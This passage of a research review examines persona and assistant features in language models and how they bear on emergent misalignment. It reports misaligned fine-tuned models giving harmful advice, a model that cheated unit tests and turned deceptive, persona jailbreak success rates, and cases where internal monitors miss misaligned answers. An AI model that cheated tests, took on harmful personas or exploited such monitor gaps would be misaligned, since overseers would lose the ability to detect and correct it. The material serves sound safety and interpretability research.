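Some of the best evidence about the last prompt token comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging its activations over short stories about each emotion, without an SAE. They then sampled a 20-token reply to each of eight prompts and compared the emotion readings before and during the reply. Readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

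This means much of a reply's emotional tone is predictable before its first word, which fits the prompt-fixed hypothesis. It would also fit the word-tracking hypothesis if the feature responds to words the model is about to write. The correlation can't distinguish these hypotheses because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over the reply. Twenty tokens is also a short span for anything to build up, and results about emotions may not apply to personas.

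*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment, with those of their originals. It used the first five tokens of 10,000 random passages of web text, where no assistant is speaking. The average difference in activations still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added it back while the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer turned to high-growth stocks.

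A shift that appears even on unrelated text works like a change in the prior. Beckmann and Butlin note that a simple fine-tuning adapter can learn to add a fixed vector to the residual stream, which is the same as steering at every token. So in an emergently misaligned model, part of the persona may be in place before any response begins, and a feature's high starting activation may not be caused by the prompt.

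The comparison covers only five tokens of web text, so it can't show whether the shift grows during a response. The traces also seem to mostly reflect the subject of the training data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them, so a model with broader training might not start with such an obvious shift.

### Evidence across turns

The closest thing to a record of a persona feature gaining strength is a ten-turn pilot by Danilov and colleagues. They used 12 emotional and 12 neutral opening prompts, had Qwen-3.7 Max play the user, and measured the feature once per turn. Llama's ISM feature rose from zero to role-play level by the fourth turn, while Gemma's was high from the start. Gemma's feature averaged 72% of its typical role-play level in the emotional conversations and 0.9% in the neutral ones.

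Gemma's immediate jump is partly a result of how the prompts were chosen. Gemma had already taken on a theatrical manner in response to six of them, and the other six were the remaining prompts that had activated the ISM feature most strongly. The selection effect therefore applies to the first turn. It doesn't explain Llama's rise, because Llama's feature had been inactive in all the single-turn assistant samples.

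The user's messages could still have caused that rise. Danilov and colleagues told Qwen to maintain the emotional tone, so every turn added a new emotional message as well as another of Llama's own replies. Keeping the user's messages but replacing Llama's earlier replies with plain ones could separate the two effects. If the feature still rose, the user's messages would be enough to explain it.

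The Llama feature also fires at the boundary just before a reply, so by the fourth turn it was already at role-play level when the reply began. The feature may build up across a conversation and still stay at a fixed level within each reply. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) tracks drift away from the assistant with one average per response, so it can't show change within a reply either.

Beckmann and Butlin studied how a character carries over from one reply to the next, using Qwen 3 32B and a conversation in which the user gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. In their first experiment, they held the model near its assistant character while it wrote, but did not intervene while it processed the user's messages. During the user's messages, readings along the Assistant Axis were almost the same as in a run with no intervention. They infer that the model uses this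 direction to represent the user at those tokens, and that the character is therefore not continuously present through the conversation.

The second experiment shifted the stored keys and values at the assistant's earlier tokens by about 15% towards the assistant, in layers 32 to 47, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 further questions, a grader rated how closely the answers matched the conscious character, from 0 to 9. The edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

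This is the most direct evidence that stored keys and values carry a character forward, a mechanism that could support build-up. However, editing stored activations is a form of steering. It shows that stored activations can set the character, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary conversation. Both experiments used one conversation and the Assistant Axis instead of a persona feature. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary.

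Characters can also fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash a character to play and compared their wording with ordinary replies. As the dialogues grew longer, wording typical of the character became rarer and ordinary wording more common. The growing conversation may dilute the description of the character while the model's default tendencies remain strong. Bayesian updating could also produce this, since every reply that sounds like the assistant is evidence that the assistant is speaking. The study examined text rather than features, but it is a good reason not to assume that a character strengthens just because it has been speaking for a while.

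### Local or lasting signals

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. Their emotion directions mostly responded to the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. When a text mentioned a calm friend and later called her "her", the calm direction became more active again at that word. The model evidently retrieved the emotion when it was needed, without keeping the direction active in between.

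Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion from any token, including tokens where the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents its readings were weak, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. If a lasting state exists, they think the model may represent it nonlinearly or store it in the keys and values for later use. Beckmann and Butlin's second experiment is consistent with storage in the keys and values.

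These results favour word-tracking, but a feature can be largely local and still carry some context. In another test, one message began by saying that a marriage had been going well and another that it had been going badly, and both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In later layers, a small difference in the "happy" reading persisted through the identical words and grew again just before the reply. Nadaf's experiment with identical responses under reckless and cautious descriptions suggests the same for personas.

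If a persona feature drops to zero during a neutral sentence, the character may still be available through the stored keys and values. The feature may also rise steadily because the text contains more and more villainous phrases, even though each phrase would have activated it just as strongly at the start of the response.

### Measuring the slope

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how a persona feature's strength changes from token to token within a single response. Demir's token-by-token viewer could show such changes, but Demir reports drift only by turn. Beckmann and Butlin mention that readings along the Assistant Axis fluctuate within a range from token to token, but this observation doesn't measure a trend.

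A simple measure is the slope of the best-fitting line through a response's readings $r_1, \dots, r_T$:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (t-\bar{t})(r_t-\bar{r})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (t-\bar{t})^2}$$

where $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages of the positions and the readings. A positive slope could be a gradual rise or a single jump, so researchers should look at the individual trajectories as well.

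The slope also needs a baseline, because activations change with position for reasons unrelated to character. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B's activations at each generated token with a reference representation of the same content. The match changed systematically through the text and improved when the text came closer to the underlying subject. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks a model's estimates of concepts such as happiness through a story, found that the activations also encode which sentence the model has reached. A persona feature whose direction overlaps with one of these position-related signals would rise or fall in any long text.

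Subtracting the average slope in ordinary assistant responses of the same length would remove much of this. Responses about the same subject make a better baseline than random ones, since an essay on tyrants may change the activation of a villain feature even if the persona stays the same. If the slope over all sampled responses is still positive after the subtraction and the conversion to probabilities, the persona does strengthen on average.

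### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

A slope shows that something changed but not why. Three interventions would help to find the cause.

One test presents the same 100-token villainous passage to the model as its own reply, as a message from the user, or as a quotation that its own reply goes on to criticise. The word-tracking hypothesis predicts the same readings on the passage in all three cases, while the build-up hypothesis predicts that the feature rises most when the passage is the model's own speech. The model may use the same direction to represent a villainous user, so the most informative readings are on a neutral sentence that the assistant says after the passage in all three versions. If those readings are higher when the villainous words were the model's own, it has carried over information about the speaker.

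**Swapped openings.** Researchers choose a prompt that only sometimes leads to a takeover, take the first $k$ tokens of a villainous response to it, and let the model continue. They repeat this with different values of $k$, and with openings from ordinary responses to the same prompt. The prompt-fixed hypothesis predicts that the opening makes little difference, while the build-up hypothesis predicts more takeovers as the villainous opening gets longer. With the constant evidence assumed earlier, a calibrated model would continue as the villain 11% of the time after 50 villainous tokens and 60% after 100.

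Even if the persona takes over more often after a longer opening, the feature may only be tracking villainous words, since more of them may follow. To rule this out, the researchers need to insert the same neutral sentence after each opening and measure the feature there, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the marriage and the party. The openings should come from the model's own samples, because the model may treat a villainous passage by another author as a quotation or a mistake.

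In a **steering-and-release** test, researchers amplify the feature for the first 20 tokens of the response, then stop. If the feature only tracks words, its activation should return to the level the current words would normally produce. If the character depends mainly on the vector at the last token before the response, steering only that token should work nearly as well as steering all 20.

The Bayesian account makes a more exact prediction. Suppose steering adds 4.6 nats to the villain persona's log-odds, which raises its probability from 1% to 50%. If the villain then speaks for 20 tokens and each token adds 0.05 nats of evidence, the text adds 1 nat. When steering stops, the 4.6 nats disappear but the 1 nat remains, so the probability falls to 2.7%. If the villain keeps speaking in most of these responses, the evidence from the text is too weak to explain why.

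The most likely alternative is that the keys and values stored during steering still push the model towards the villain. Researchers can test this by running the same text through the unsteered model, which replaces those keys and values with ordinary ones, and letting the model continue from there. The villain will disappear if the stored activations were sustaining it, and remain if the text alone is enough. Researchers should also record related features during this test, because steering usually affects more than its target. In *Stories in Space*, for example, steering towards sadness also changed the model's estimate of anger.

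## How persona features and assistant features affect each other

When a villain feature strengthens during a response, the features tied to the ordinary assistant may weaken, which would suggest that another character has replaced the assistant. If those features stay as active as before, the assistant may instead be playing the villain as a part.

### The features that fall after bad-advice training

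Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature among those that rose when GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI used the same SAE and method to study the 1,000 features that fell most. These have negative numbers, so #-1 is the feature that fell most.

To test whether losing a feature mattered, the researchers added its decoder direction back to the misaligned models at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of a residual-stream vector. Of the ten features that best restored normal behaviour, seven respond to answers or advice: explanatory content (#-1), two parts of question-and-answer text (#-348 and #-278), directive, planning and lifestyle advice (#-505, #-135 and #-950), and supportive advice from peers (#-860). The other three respond to sad news (#-66), quotations in official announcements (#-75) and formal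 documentation (#-249). These three may work by making the model sound too serious for sarcastic bad advice, in which case they are not really part of the assistant's character.

Feature #-1 had the largest effect. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while each of the other re-aligning features made more answers incoherent. In chats, #-1 is most active at the formatting token that opens each assistant message, and no other feature in the dictionary is as active there. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt, on "you" in the user's message and on many tokens of the reply. The model gives plain, practical advice when #-1 is steered up and whimsical, abstract answers when it is steered down.

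The web pages that activate #-1 most are instructional, which suggests it could be a feature for explanatory prose, but its peak at the opening token counts against this because the model has not yet written any prose. When GPT-4o answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, eight other features distinguished the assistant's answers better than #-1 did. #-1 is therefore a strong sign of the assistant, but probably not the only one.

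Vetter and colleagues found that features for refusal, empathetic language and assistant identity fell in smaller open models too. Restoring a single feature again went a long way in models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Restored feature | Misalignment before | Misalignment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | assistant role-claims | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | safety consent warning | 20.7% | 2.5% |
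| Gemma 2 9B | polite uncertainty markers | 27.5% | 1.3% |

The effect usually carried over to models trained on bad legal advice, but less well to models trained on bad security advice. Incoherence did not fall, so the result for #-1 in GPT-4o remains unusual.

### The asymmetry

Persona features can steer a model towards misalignment or away from it, but OpenAI found that many of the features that best re-align a misaligned model when added to it do little when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. OpenAI infers that persona features drive misalignment, while assistant features protect against it.

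A difference in strength between persona and assistant features could produce the same pattern. Suppose the log odds of a misaligned answer are −9 in the normal model, a probability of about 0.01%, and −1 in the misaligned one, a probability of 27%. Restoring an assistant feature that shifts the log odds by 4 would lower the misaligned model to −5, or 0.7%. Subtracting the same feature from the normal model would raise it to −5 as well. Restoring the feature would therefore seem to fix the misaligned model, while subtracting it would seem to have no effect on the normal one, although the shift is the same size. Adding a persona feature that shifts the log odds by 10 would raise the normal model to +1, or 73%. Subtracting several assistant features at once would help distinguish the explanations. If assistant features are only weaker than persona features, removing enough of them together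 should eventually produce misalignment.

Another, simpler reason to expect an asymmetry is that weakening the assistant lets other characters appear, and most characters are not malicious. The whimsical answers that GPT-4o gives without #-1 fit this explanation, as do the results for the Assistant Axis.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model is from its default character without using an SAE. Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a bard, a consultant and a swarm. Each role had five system prompts, and the models gave 1,200 responses per role to a shared list of 240 questions. A grading model picked out the responses that fully adopted the role. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of those responses to get a vector $\bar h_r$ for each role $r$, and did the same for the default assistant.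 The axis is the difference

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r,$$

where $R$ is the number of roles. A high projection on $v$ means the model is close to its default character. The direction is also close to the one along which the roles differ most from one another. At one end of that direction are roles such as evaluator and consultant, with the default assistant near the extreme, and at the other are ghosts, bards and tricksters.

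Steering models away from the assistant persona makes them stop identifying as AIs. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma respond in a mystical, theatrical style.

Without steering, persona jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant made them much less effective. Steering away raised the success rate only slightly, though the high starting rates left limited room for an increase. In another experiment, Qwen played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. It rarely complied if its first response had been near the assistant end of the axis. Far from that end, compliance depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from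 the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. As with the GPT-4o features, being close to the assistant protects against harm, but moving away only makes harm possible.

A gentler intervention, called activation capping, changes the model only when it has moved too far from the assistant. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it applies

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

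to the residual-stream vector $h$ at each token. If the threshold $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, this adds $2v$ and brings the projection back to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping eight layers in Qwen or sixteen in Llama cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

Steering down either the axis or #-1 moves the model away from plain helpfulness, towards theatrical or whimsical writing. Both also draw on material that models learn before chat training. The SAE that contains #-1 came from GPT-4o's base model, and steering two base models along the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. However, #-1 is a single feature, whereas the axis is an average difference that probably combines many features. Comparing the axis with the decoder directions of an SAE for the same model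 would show which features it combines, but no such comparison appears to exist for #-1. A persona feature can also help identify the new character, which the axis cannot do because angels and demons get similar readings.

### The assistant within role-play

Danilov and colleagues found 15 features in Gemma-3-4B that bring out the assistant when amplified, and sorted them by effect. Six trait features give other characters the assistant's habits, such as offering help or comforting the user. Five identity features make characters describe themselves as an AI or behave like an overeager assistant. The last four make the assistant appear as a separate speaker, who comments on how it would play the part instead of playing it.

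The trait features are active in most role-play, though less often than when the assistant speaks for itself. The table gives the average share of samples in which each feature fires:

| Features | Assistant | Role-play | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 trait features | 81.8% | 56.6% | at most 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 9 trait and identity features | 74.2% | 56.4% | at most 0.1% |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played characters keep an assistant core, which characters in stories lack. Even the role of Poppy the dog kept some of this core. For role-played characters, the model adds an immersive state and details of the character to the core. Gemma's feature for validating the user's emotions fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four roles. An early feature for being an AI fired in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the role.

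Individual features differ widely from the averages, and the set-up is biased towards this conclusion in two ways. All four roles are harmless, and two of them, a teacher and a robot, resemble an assistant. Most of the messages are also emotional, so a kind teacher would comfort the user whether or not the model retained anything of the assistant. Stories also differ from role-play in that their characters have no user to answer, so what Danilov and colleagues call the assistant's core may partly be a set of habits for replying to someone. Recording the same features while Gemma played a cruel character in conversation would help to settle this.

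The four summoning features are a poor choice for tracking the assistant because they fire mostly when the assistant is not the speaker. One fires at the start of every requested story. Three of them, when steered, can still bring back the assistant after a character has begun speaking, but only if the steering covers part of a later user message. Danilov and colleagues think the assistant's return is therefore linked to how the model processes its task while reading that message.

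### Suppressing a narrative feature brings the assistant back

Danilov and colleagues found 92 narrative features across three layers of Gemma that make its writing more vivid and literary. Suppressing 11 of them also brought back the assistant, either as a commentator or as a plainer voice for the character. Nine of the 11 are nearly inactive when the assistant speaks. Two of the 11 are the features tied to Immersive Simulation Mode.

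The reverse effect is weaker. Suppressing four of the assistant features made the writing more literary. Danilov and colleagues also found no feature that adds only the assistant's manner of speaking. They think this manner is what remains when the immersive mode is off.

None of the 86 random directions that passed their steering test showed this antagonism. This is weak evidence, because only about 2.6 would have shown it even at the rates of the real features.

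To measure the effect inside the model, Danilov and colleagues built their own axis, which points from the assistant towards role-play, opposite to the Assistant Axis. They ran 40 neutral prompts with and without an assigned role, averaged the residual stream over each response, and took the difference between the two conditions. They then steered each feature up and down on 40 other prompts that assigned a role. At every later layer, they measured how much further towards role-play the model was when they steered up than when they steered down, which they called the separation.

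A feature can produce some separation just because its direction overlaps with the axis. To allow for this, the researchers steered with 40 random SAE features and fitted a line that predicts a feature's separation from its cosine with the axis. They scored each feature by

$$z = \frac{\text{separation} - \text{predicted separation}}{\text{spread of the random features around the line}}.$$

For example, if a narrative feature has a separation of 1.5, the line predicts 0.4 and the spread is 0.5, then $z = 2.2$.

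At their best layers, the 11 features scored between 1.0 and 3.7. Those at layer 9 averaged 2.1 at layer 20, although one moved the model in the wrong direction until layer 21. Choosing the best of many layers inflates a score, so a score near 1 means little. Danilov and colleagues report p-values mostly below one in a million. These show that an effect repeats across prompts, but a random feature with a steady effect could also produce them. Scores above 2 are more convincing, especially since the text changed in the same direction.

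The four assistant features had mixed effects. One, for offering the user help, moved the model clearly towards the assistant, with a score of −3.4. Another makes characters describe themselves in terms that suggest an AI, yet it moved the model towards role-play, with a score of 2.6. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.48 with one of the narrative features, so it may be part assistant feature and part narrative feature. A feature's label is therefore not enough to show whether it moves the model towards the assistant or towards role-play.

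### Replacement or layering

In the replacement account, another character takes the assistant's place, so assistant features become less active as persona features become more active. In the layering account, the model adds a character to an assistant core that stays active. The evidence for replacement comes mainly from fine-tuned models and the evidence for layering mainly from prompted ones, so each account could be correct for the kind of model it is based on. However, OpenAI speculates that learning any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

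*The persona selection model* treats the assistant as one of many characters that a model can simulate, which fits most naturally with the idea that a persona replaces the assistant. Steering results fit this idea too. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes features in Claude Haiku for children's speech and for the assistant playing a child. When researchers asked the model its age, it answered that it was Claude, an AI, but when they amplified one of these features, it said it was five years old. Strong steering can evidently override the assistant's identity, but it may have a larger effect than an ordinary prompt would.

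The replacement account does not fully explain fine-tuned models. The misaligned GPT-4o that recommended robbing a bank still answered the question with a tidy list, as the assistant would. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind an existing persona to the assistant role. The model would then keep the assistant's role and habits but play a different character in that role.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some parts of the assistant can change without others. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure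 code or on bad legal or security advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet when the researchers sampled ten responses to each question, these last three models gave at least one harmful response to between 65% and 97% of questions. A preliminary analysis found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment, which would allow one to change without the other.

Other experiments in 2026 tracked the vectors for dozens of roles through harmful fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Most of the movement was a single shift shared by all the roles, but the assistant's vector often moved further than the rest. Within each family, the models whose assistant vector had moved furthest relative to the other roles were the most misaligned. This favours the explanation that misalignment comes from a change in the assistant itself rather than a corruption of every character.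 However, each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and the shared shift also appeared in a model that stayed well behaved.

A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 personas. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In a large Qwen model, the vectors for different personas also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. In the experiments that tracked role vectors, however, they varied along more directions after every fine-tuning run. Those experiments averaged over responses, whereas Costa and Vicente read the last token of the prompt, so the results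 may not be comparable. If persona representations collapse, a persona feature found in the original model may be a less reliable sign of the same character after fine-tuning.

Not all prompted characters fit the layering account either. Lu and colleagues had to separate responses in which the model fully adopted a role from those in which it still called itself an AI. Capping produced an intermediate case. When a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, the capped model kept the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

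Replacement and layering therefore look more like two ends of a scale than rival mechanisms. The trait features of role-played characters also fire less often than the assistant's, as expected if replacement is partial. A fall in #-1's average does not show that it disappeared. To test this directly, researchers could record #-1 while an ordinary GPT-4o plays a villain on request, and record Gemma's trait features in a misaligned copy of Gemma. Neither result appears to have been published.

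### Reading the two traces together

To apply this to a single response, a researcher can plot a few assistant features and a few persona features over the same tokens. Each feature needs its own baseline at each position. Suppose feature #-1 usually has an activation of 10 at the token that opens a reply and 2 afterwards. If its activations in a response are 10, 2, 2, 0 and 0, the drop at the second token is normal, and the response first departs from the baseline at the fourth. "High" and "low" in the table are relative to ordinary assistant replies at the same position.

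| Assistant features | Persona features | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The assistant is speaking as usual. |
| High | High | A character is layered on the assistant, or the assistant is quoting or discussing such a character. |
| Low | High | Another character has largely replaced the assistant, or the model is narrating a story. |
| Low | Low | A character is speaking that none of the chosen features covers, or the text is of a kind that activates neither group. |

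These readings are inferred from averages, and nobody has tested the table on labelled responses. The safest approach is to use trait and identity features for the assistant and check by steering that each one moves the model in the right direction. Plotting the projections is also useful because, in some SAEs, a burst of persona features can push an assistant feature's activation to zero.

### Which changes first

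No published study appears to show whether assistant features fall before persona features rise within a response. The studies that measured both kinds of feature all pooled their readings, which discards the order.

Some of the change may happen before the first word of the reply. Feature #-1 peaks at the token that opens the reply, and one of Gemma's immersive features fires mainly on the newline just before it. The two features come from different models, so their timing can't be used to determine which one affects the other.

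Two features in the same SAE are read from the same vector, so neither can come before the other at a given token. A narrative feature at layer 9 can affect a trait feature at layer 17 on the same token, because the model computes layer 17 later. A change at layer 17 can affect layer 9 only by changing the next token the model writes, because information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

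Researchers could test how narrative features affect trait features by taking a finished role-play response and suppressing a narrative feature at layer 9 on one token, keeping the text unchanged. If the trait features at layer 17 rise on that token, the narrative feature had been lowering them. If they stay higher on later tokens, attention must have carried the effect forward, since the words are the same. To test the other direction, researchers could suppress a trait feature at layer 17, let the model write freely, and count how many words pass before the narrative feature at layer 9 changes.

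## How reliably a persona feature flags a takeover

Most published detection scores for persona features, though they look impressive, are for whole models or prompts. Detecting a persona takeover is harder because a monitor must classify individual responses and, ideally, find the token where the change began.

| What the detector judges | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| A model | Has training made it misaligned? |
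| A prompt | Does it invite a bad character? |
| A response | Has a character nobody asked for taken over from the assistant? |
| A token | Did the takeover begin here? |

A persona feature can distinguish a misaligned model from a normal one almost perfectly and still be a poor detector on single responses, because a model can be judged on many responses at once. Such detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose a feature's mean activation per response averages 1.0 in a normal model and 1.3 in a misaligned one, with a standard deviation of 1 between responses. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the AUROC is 0.58 for single responses, 0.92 for averages over 44 responses and above 0.999 for averages over 400.

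### Flagging a misaligned model

In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues could perfectly separate the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones using the change in feature #10, the toxic persona, averaged over 44 test prompts. They could also classify the models accurately from the average activation on any single prompt, using the features that steer misalignment most strongly. Prompts designed to bring out misalignment worked better than ordinary instructions.

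These scores are probably optimistic, because nine of the misaligned models were used to select the features. The single-prompt test also measured how well the features identified which model was running, regardless of how it answered. High activation therefore counted as a success even when a misaligned model gave a harmless answer, which would be a false alarm if the goal were to monitor responses.

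A stricter test uses training data that the detector was not fitted on. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models and saved a copy of each, called a checkpoint, every ten training steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They fitted detectors on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Of those checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

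| Detector's input | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions, such as honesty and power-seeking | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| An SAE with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The SAE's poor result is weak evidence against persona features. The SAE had 256 features, compared with 2.1 million in the GPT-4o dictionary, and the detector used all 256 together instead of a few that had passed a steering test. The "evil" direction is more like feature #10. It flagged nearly every dangerous checkpoint but also a quarter of the safe ones, which suggests that perfect separation might not hold if the training data changed.

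### Early warnings during training

Feature #10's activation sometimes rises before the usual tests detect misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect data in different proportions. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples contained malicious code or bad health advice, although the resulting models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment had appeared by 25% incorrect data for health advice and by 75% for code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar claim for CANARY, a system that detects harmful training data from a model's internal states. CANARY's developer found no visible trace in the model's output when less than 7.5% of the data was harmful.

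The version of GPT-4o that learned to cheat on unit tests became more deceptive but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Feature #10 was more active in this version than in one trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The feature seems to have correctly flagged deception that the main test missed.

Feature #10 can also help sort the training data. Steering with it makes bad advice more likely, so Wang and colleagues used the resulting change in loss to classify data as correct or incorrect. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples. A perfect classifier would score 1, and a random classifier's score would equal the share of positive cases.

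A usable alarm needs a threshold high enough to ignore the smaller increases that training on good advice can cause. It is also unclear how often internal signals appear before misaligned behavior. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, the seven-direction detector fired before misalignment crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full evaluation.

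The signal can also outlast the behaviour. When Wang's team retrained a misaligned code model on correct health advice, only about 0.5% of its answers remained misaligned, but feature #10 did not return to its original level. This could be a false alarm, or it could reflect a real change that remained, since the retrained model still wrote more insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

These warnings are early relative to training or testing, but none shows that the feature rises before the first visible word of a takeover.

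### Misaligned answers that feature #10 misses

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable functions from public code and low-quality answers to maths questions. Some of these models began giving misaligned answers after five to ten training steps, with little activation of feature #10.

Whether these count as misses depends on the detector's purpose. Benign human-written data had nearly the same effect as bad data, and the misaligned answers came mostly from models that had become incoherent. With a limit on incoherence, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset. One model, trained on ordinary Python functions, advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". The advice is crude, but it doesn't read like the comically evil character researchers get when they amplify feature #10.

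Wang's team suspects that this training makes the output garbled and provocative, so that some of it happens to count as misaligned. If so, no misaligned persona had taken over, and the feature's low activation was correct. A safety team that relied on the feature to find harmful answers would still have missed these answers.

### Flagging a prompt that invites a character

In the best-known test on single texts, Wang and colleagues scored prompts by feature #10's highest activation on any token. They used 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a language model judge which prompts describe a transgressive persona in detail. The score separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

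These AUROCs are strong, but they don't give the number of false alarms. If the activations in each group followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that flagged 1% of negatives would catch 56% of persona jailbreaks at an AUROC of 0.96 and 41% at 0.93. Flagging only 0.1% of negatives would reduce these catch rates to 27% and 16%. Real activations are not normal, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

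Prompt length may also have raised the score, because a prompt that describes a persona in detail is usually longer than an ordinary instruction, and a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. Comparing prompts of equal length would show how much of the score is due to length. The other jailbreaks are probably closer in length to ordinary instructions, so 0.93 is the more informative result.

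Even a perfect prompt classifier would not detect takeovers. The model may refuse a persona jailbreak, and if it replies in character, it is doing role-play the user requested. A takeover can also follow an innocent prompt. The classifier would be most useful for telling a monitor whether the user had asked for a character, since a reply only counts as a takeover if the user had not.

### Flagging a response

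No published study or system card appears to report how many persona takeovers a feature detects in individual responses, or how many false alarms it raises. The closest evidence comes from the features for Immersive Simulation Mode (ISM).

Gemma's ISM feature №133 fired in 4.3% of the ordinary assistant samples, with rates of 23% for stress and 16.2% for anger. Danilov and colleagues found the same rate for anger. Some of the replies in which the feature fired may be takeovers even though nobody had requested a character, so they shouldn't all be counted as false alarms.

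The printed examples include some plausible detections. When a user said they envied the model's stamina, Gemma replied with a soft chuckle in brackets, as if it had a body, and described its energy as "a bit of a performance". When another user jokingly called it a "wise digital oracle", Gemma described adjusting its "digital spectacles" before answering. The second case is less clear because the user's joke partly invited the role-play.

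The example for stress looks much more like a false alarm. A user overwhelmed by choosing a yoga mat got a reply that began by telling them to breathe and then gave practical advice. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the new reply began in almost the same way. The feature fired at the highest rate for stress, and many of those alarms may also have been for an assistant that was only being comforting. The whole dataset contains only about 320 flagged replies, so two people could label them all and provide the first estimate of the feature's precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

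Requested role-play gives a rough check on how often the feature misses a persona, since it should fire there. It fired in at least 97.5% of samples in which Gemma played a janitor, a robot or a dog, but in only 45% of those in which it played an English teacher, the role most similar to the assistant by the researchers' measure. A feature like this would probably catch a takeover by a theatrical character more reliably than one by a plausible, polite character such as a confidence trickster.

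Llama's ISM feature produced far fewer alarms, firing in 0.0% of the 7,500 single-turn assistant samples. If a detector raises no alarm in $n$ independent cases, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.04% here. The feature did less well in longer conversations. It was active in the three where Llama kept repeating safety refusals, and these count as false alarms for takeover because no other character was visible.

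Danilov and colleagues suggest that refusal may have masked the immersive state. Researchers could check by suppressing the refusal and letting the model continue. If a character then appeared, the feature would have detected a real change that the text did not show. If the ordinary assistant answered, the alarm would be false about both the text and the model's internal state.

### The nearest token-by-token study

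*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) comes closest to providing a detector that works within a response. Its target is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, so the results are only indirectly relevant to personas.

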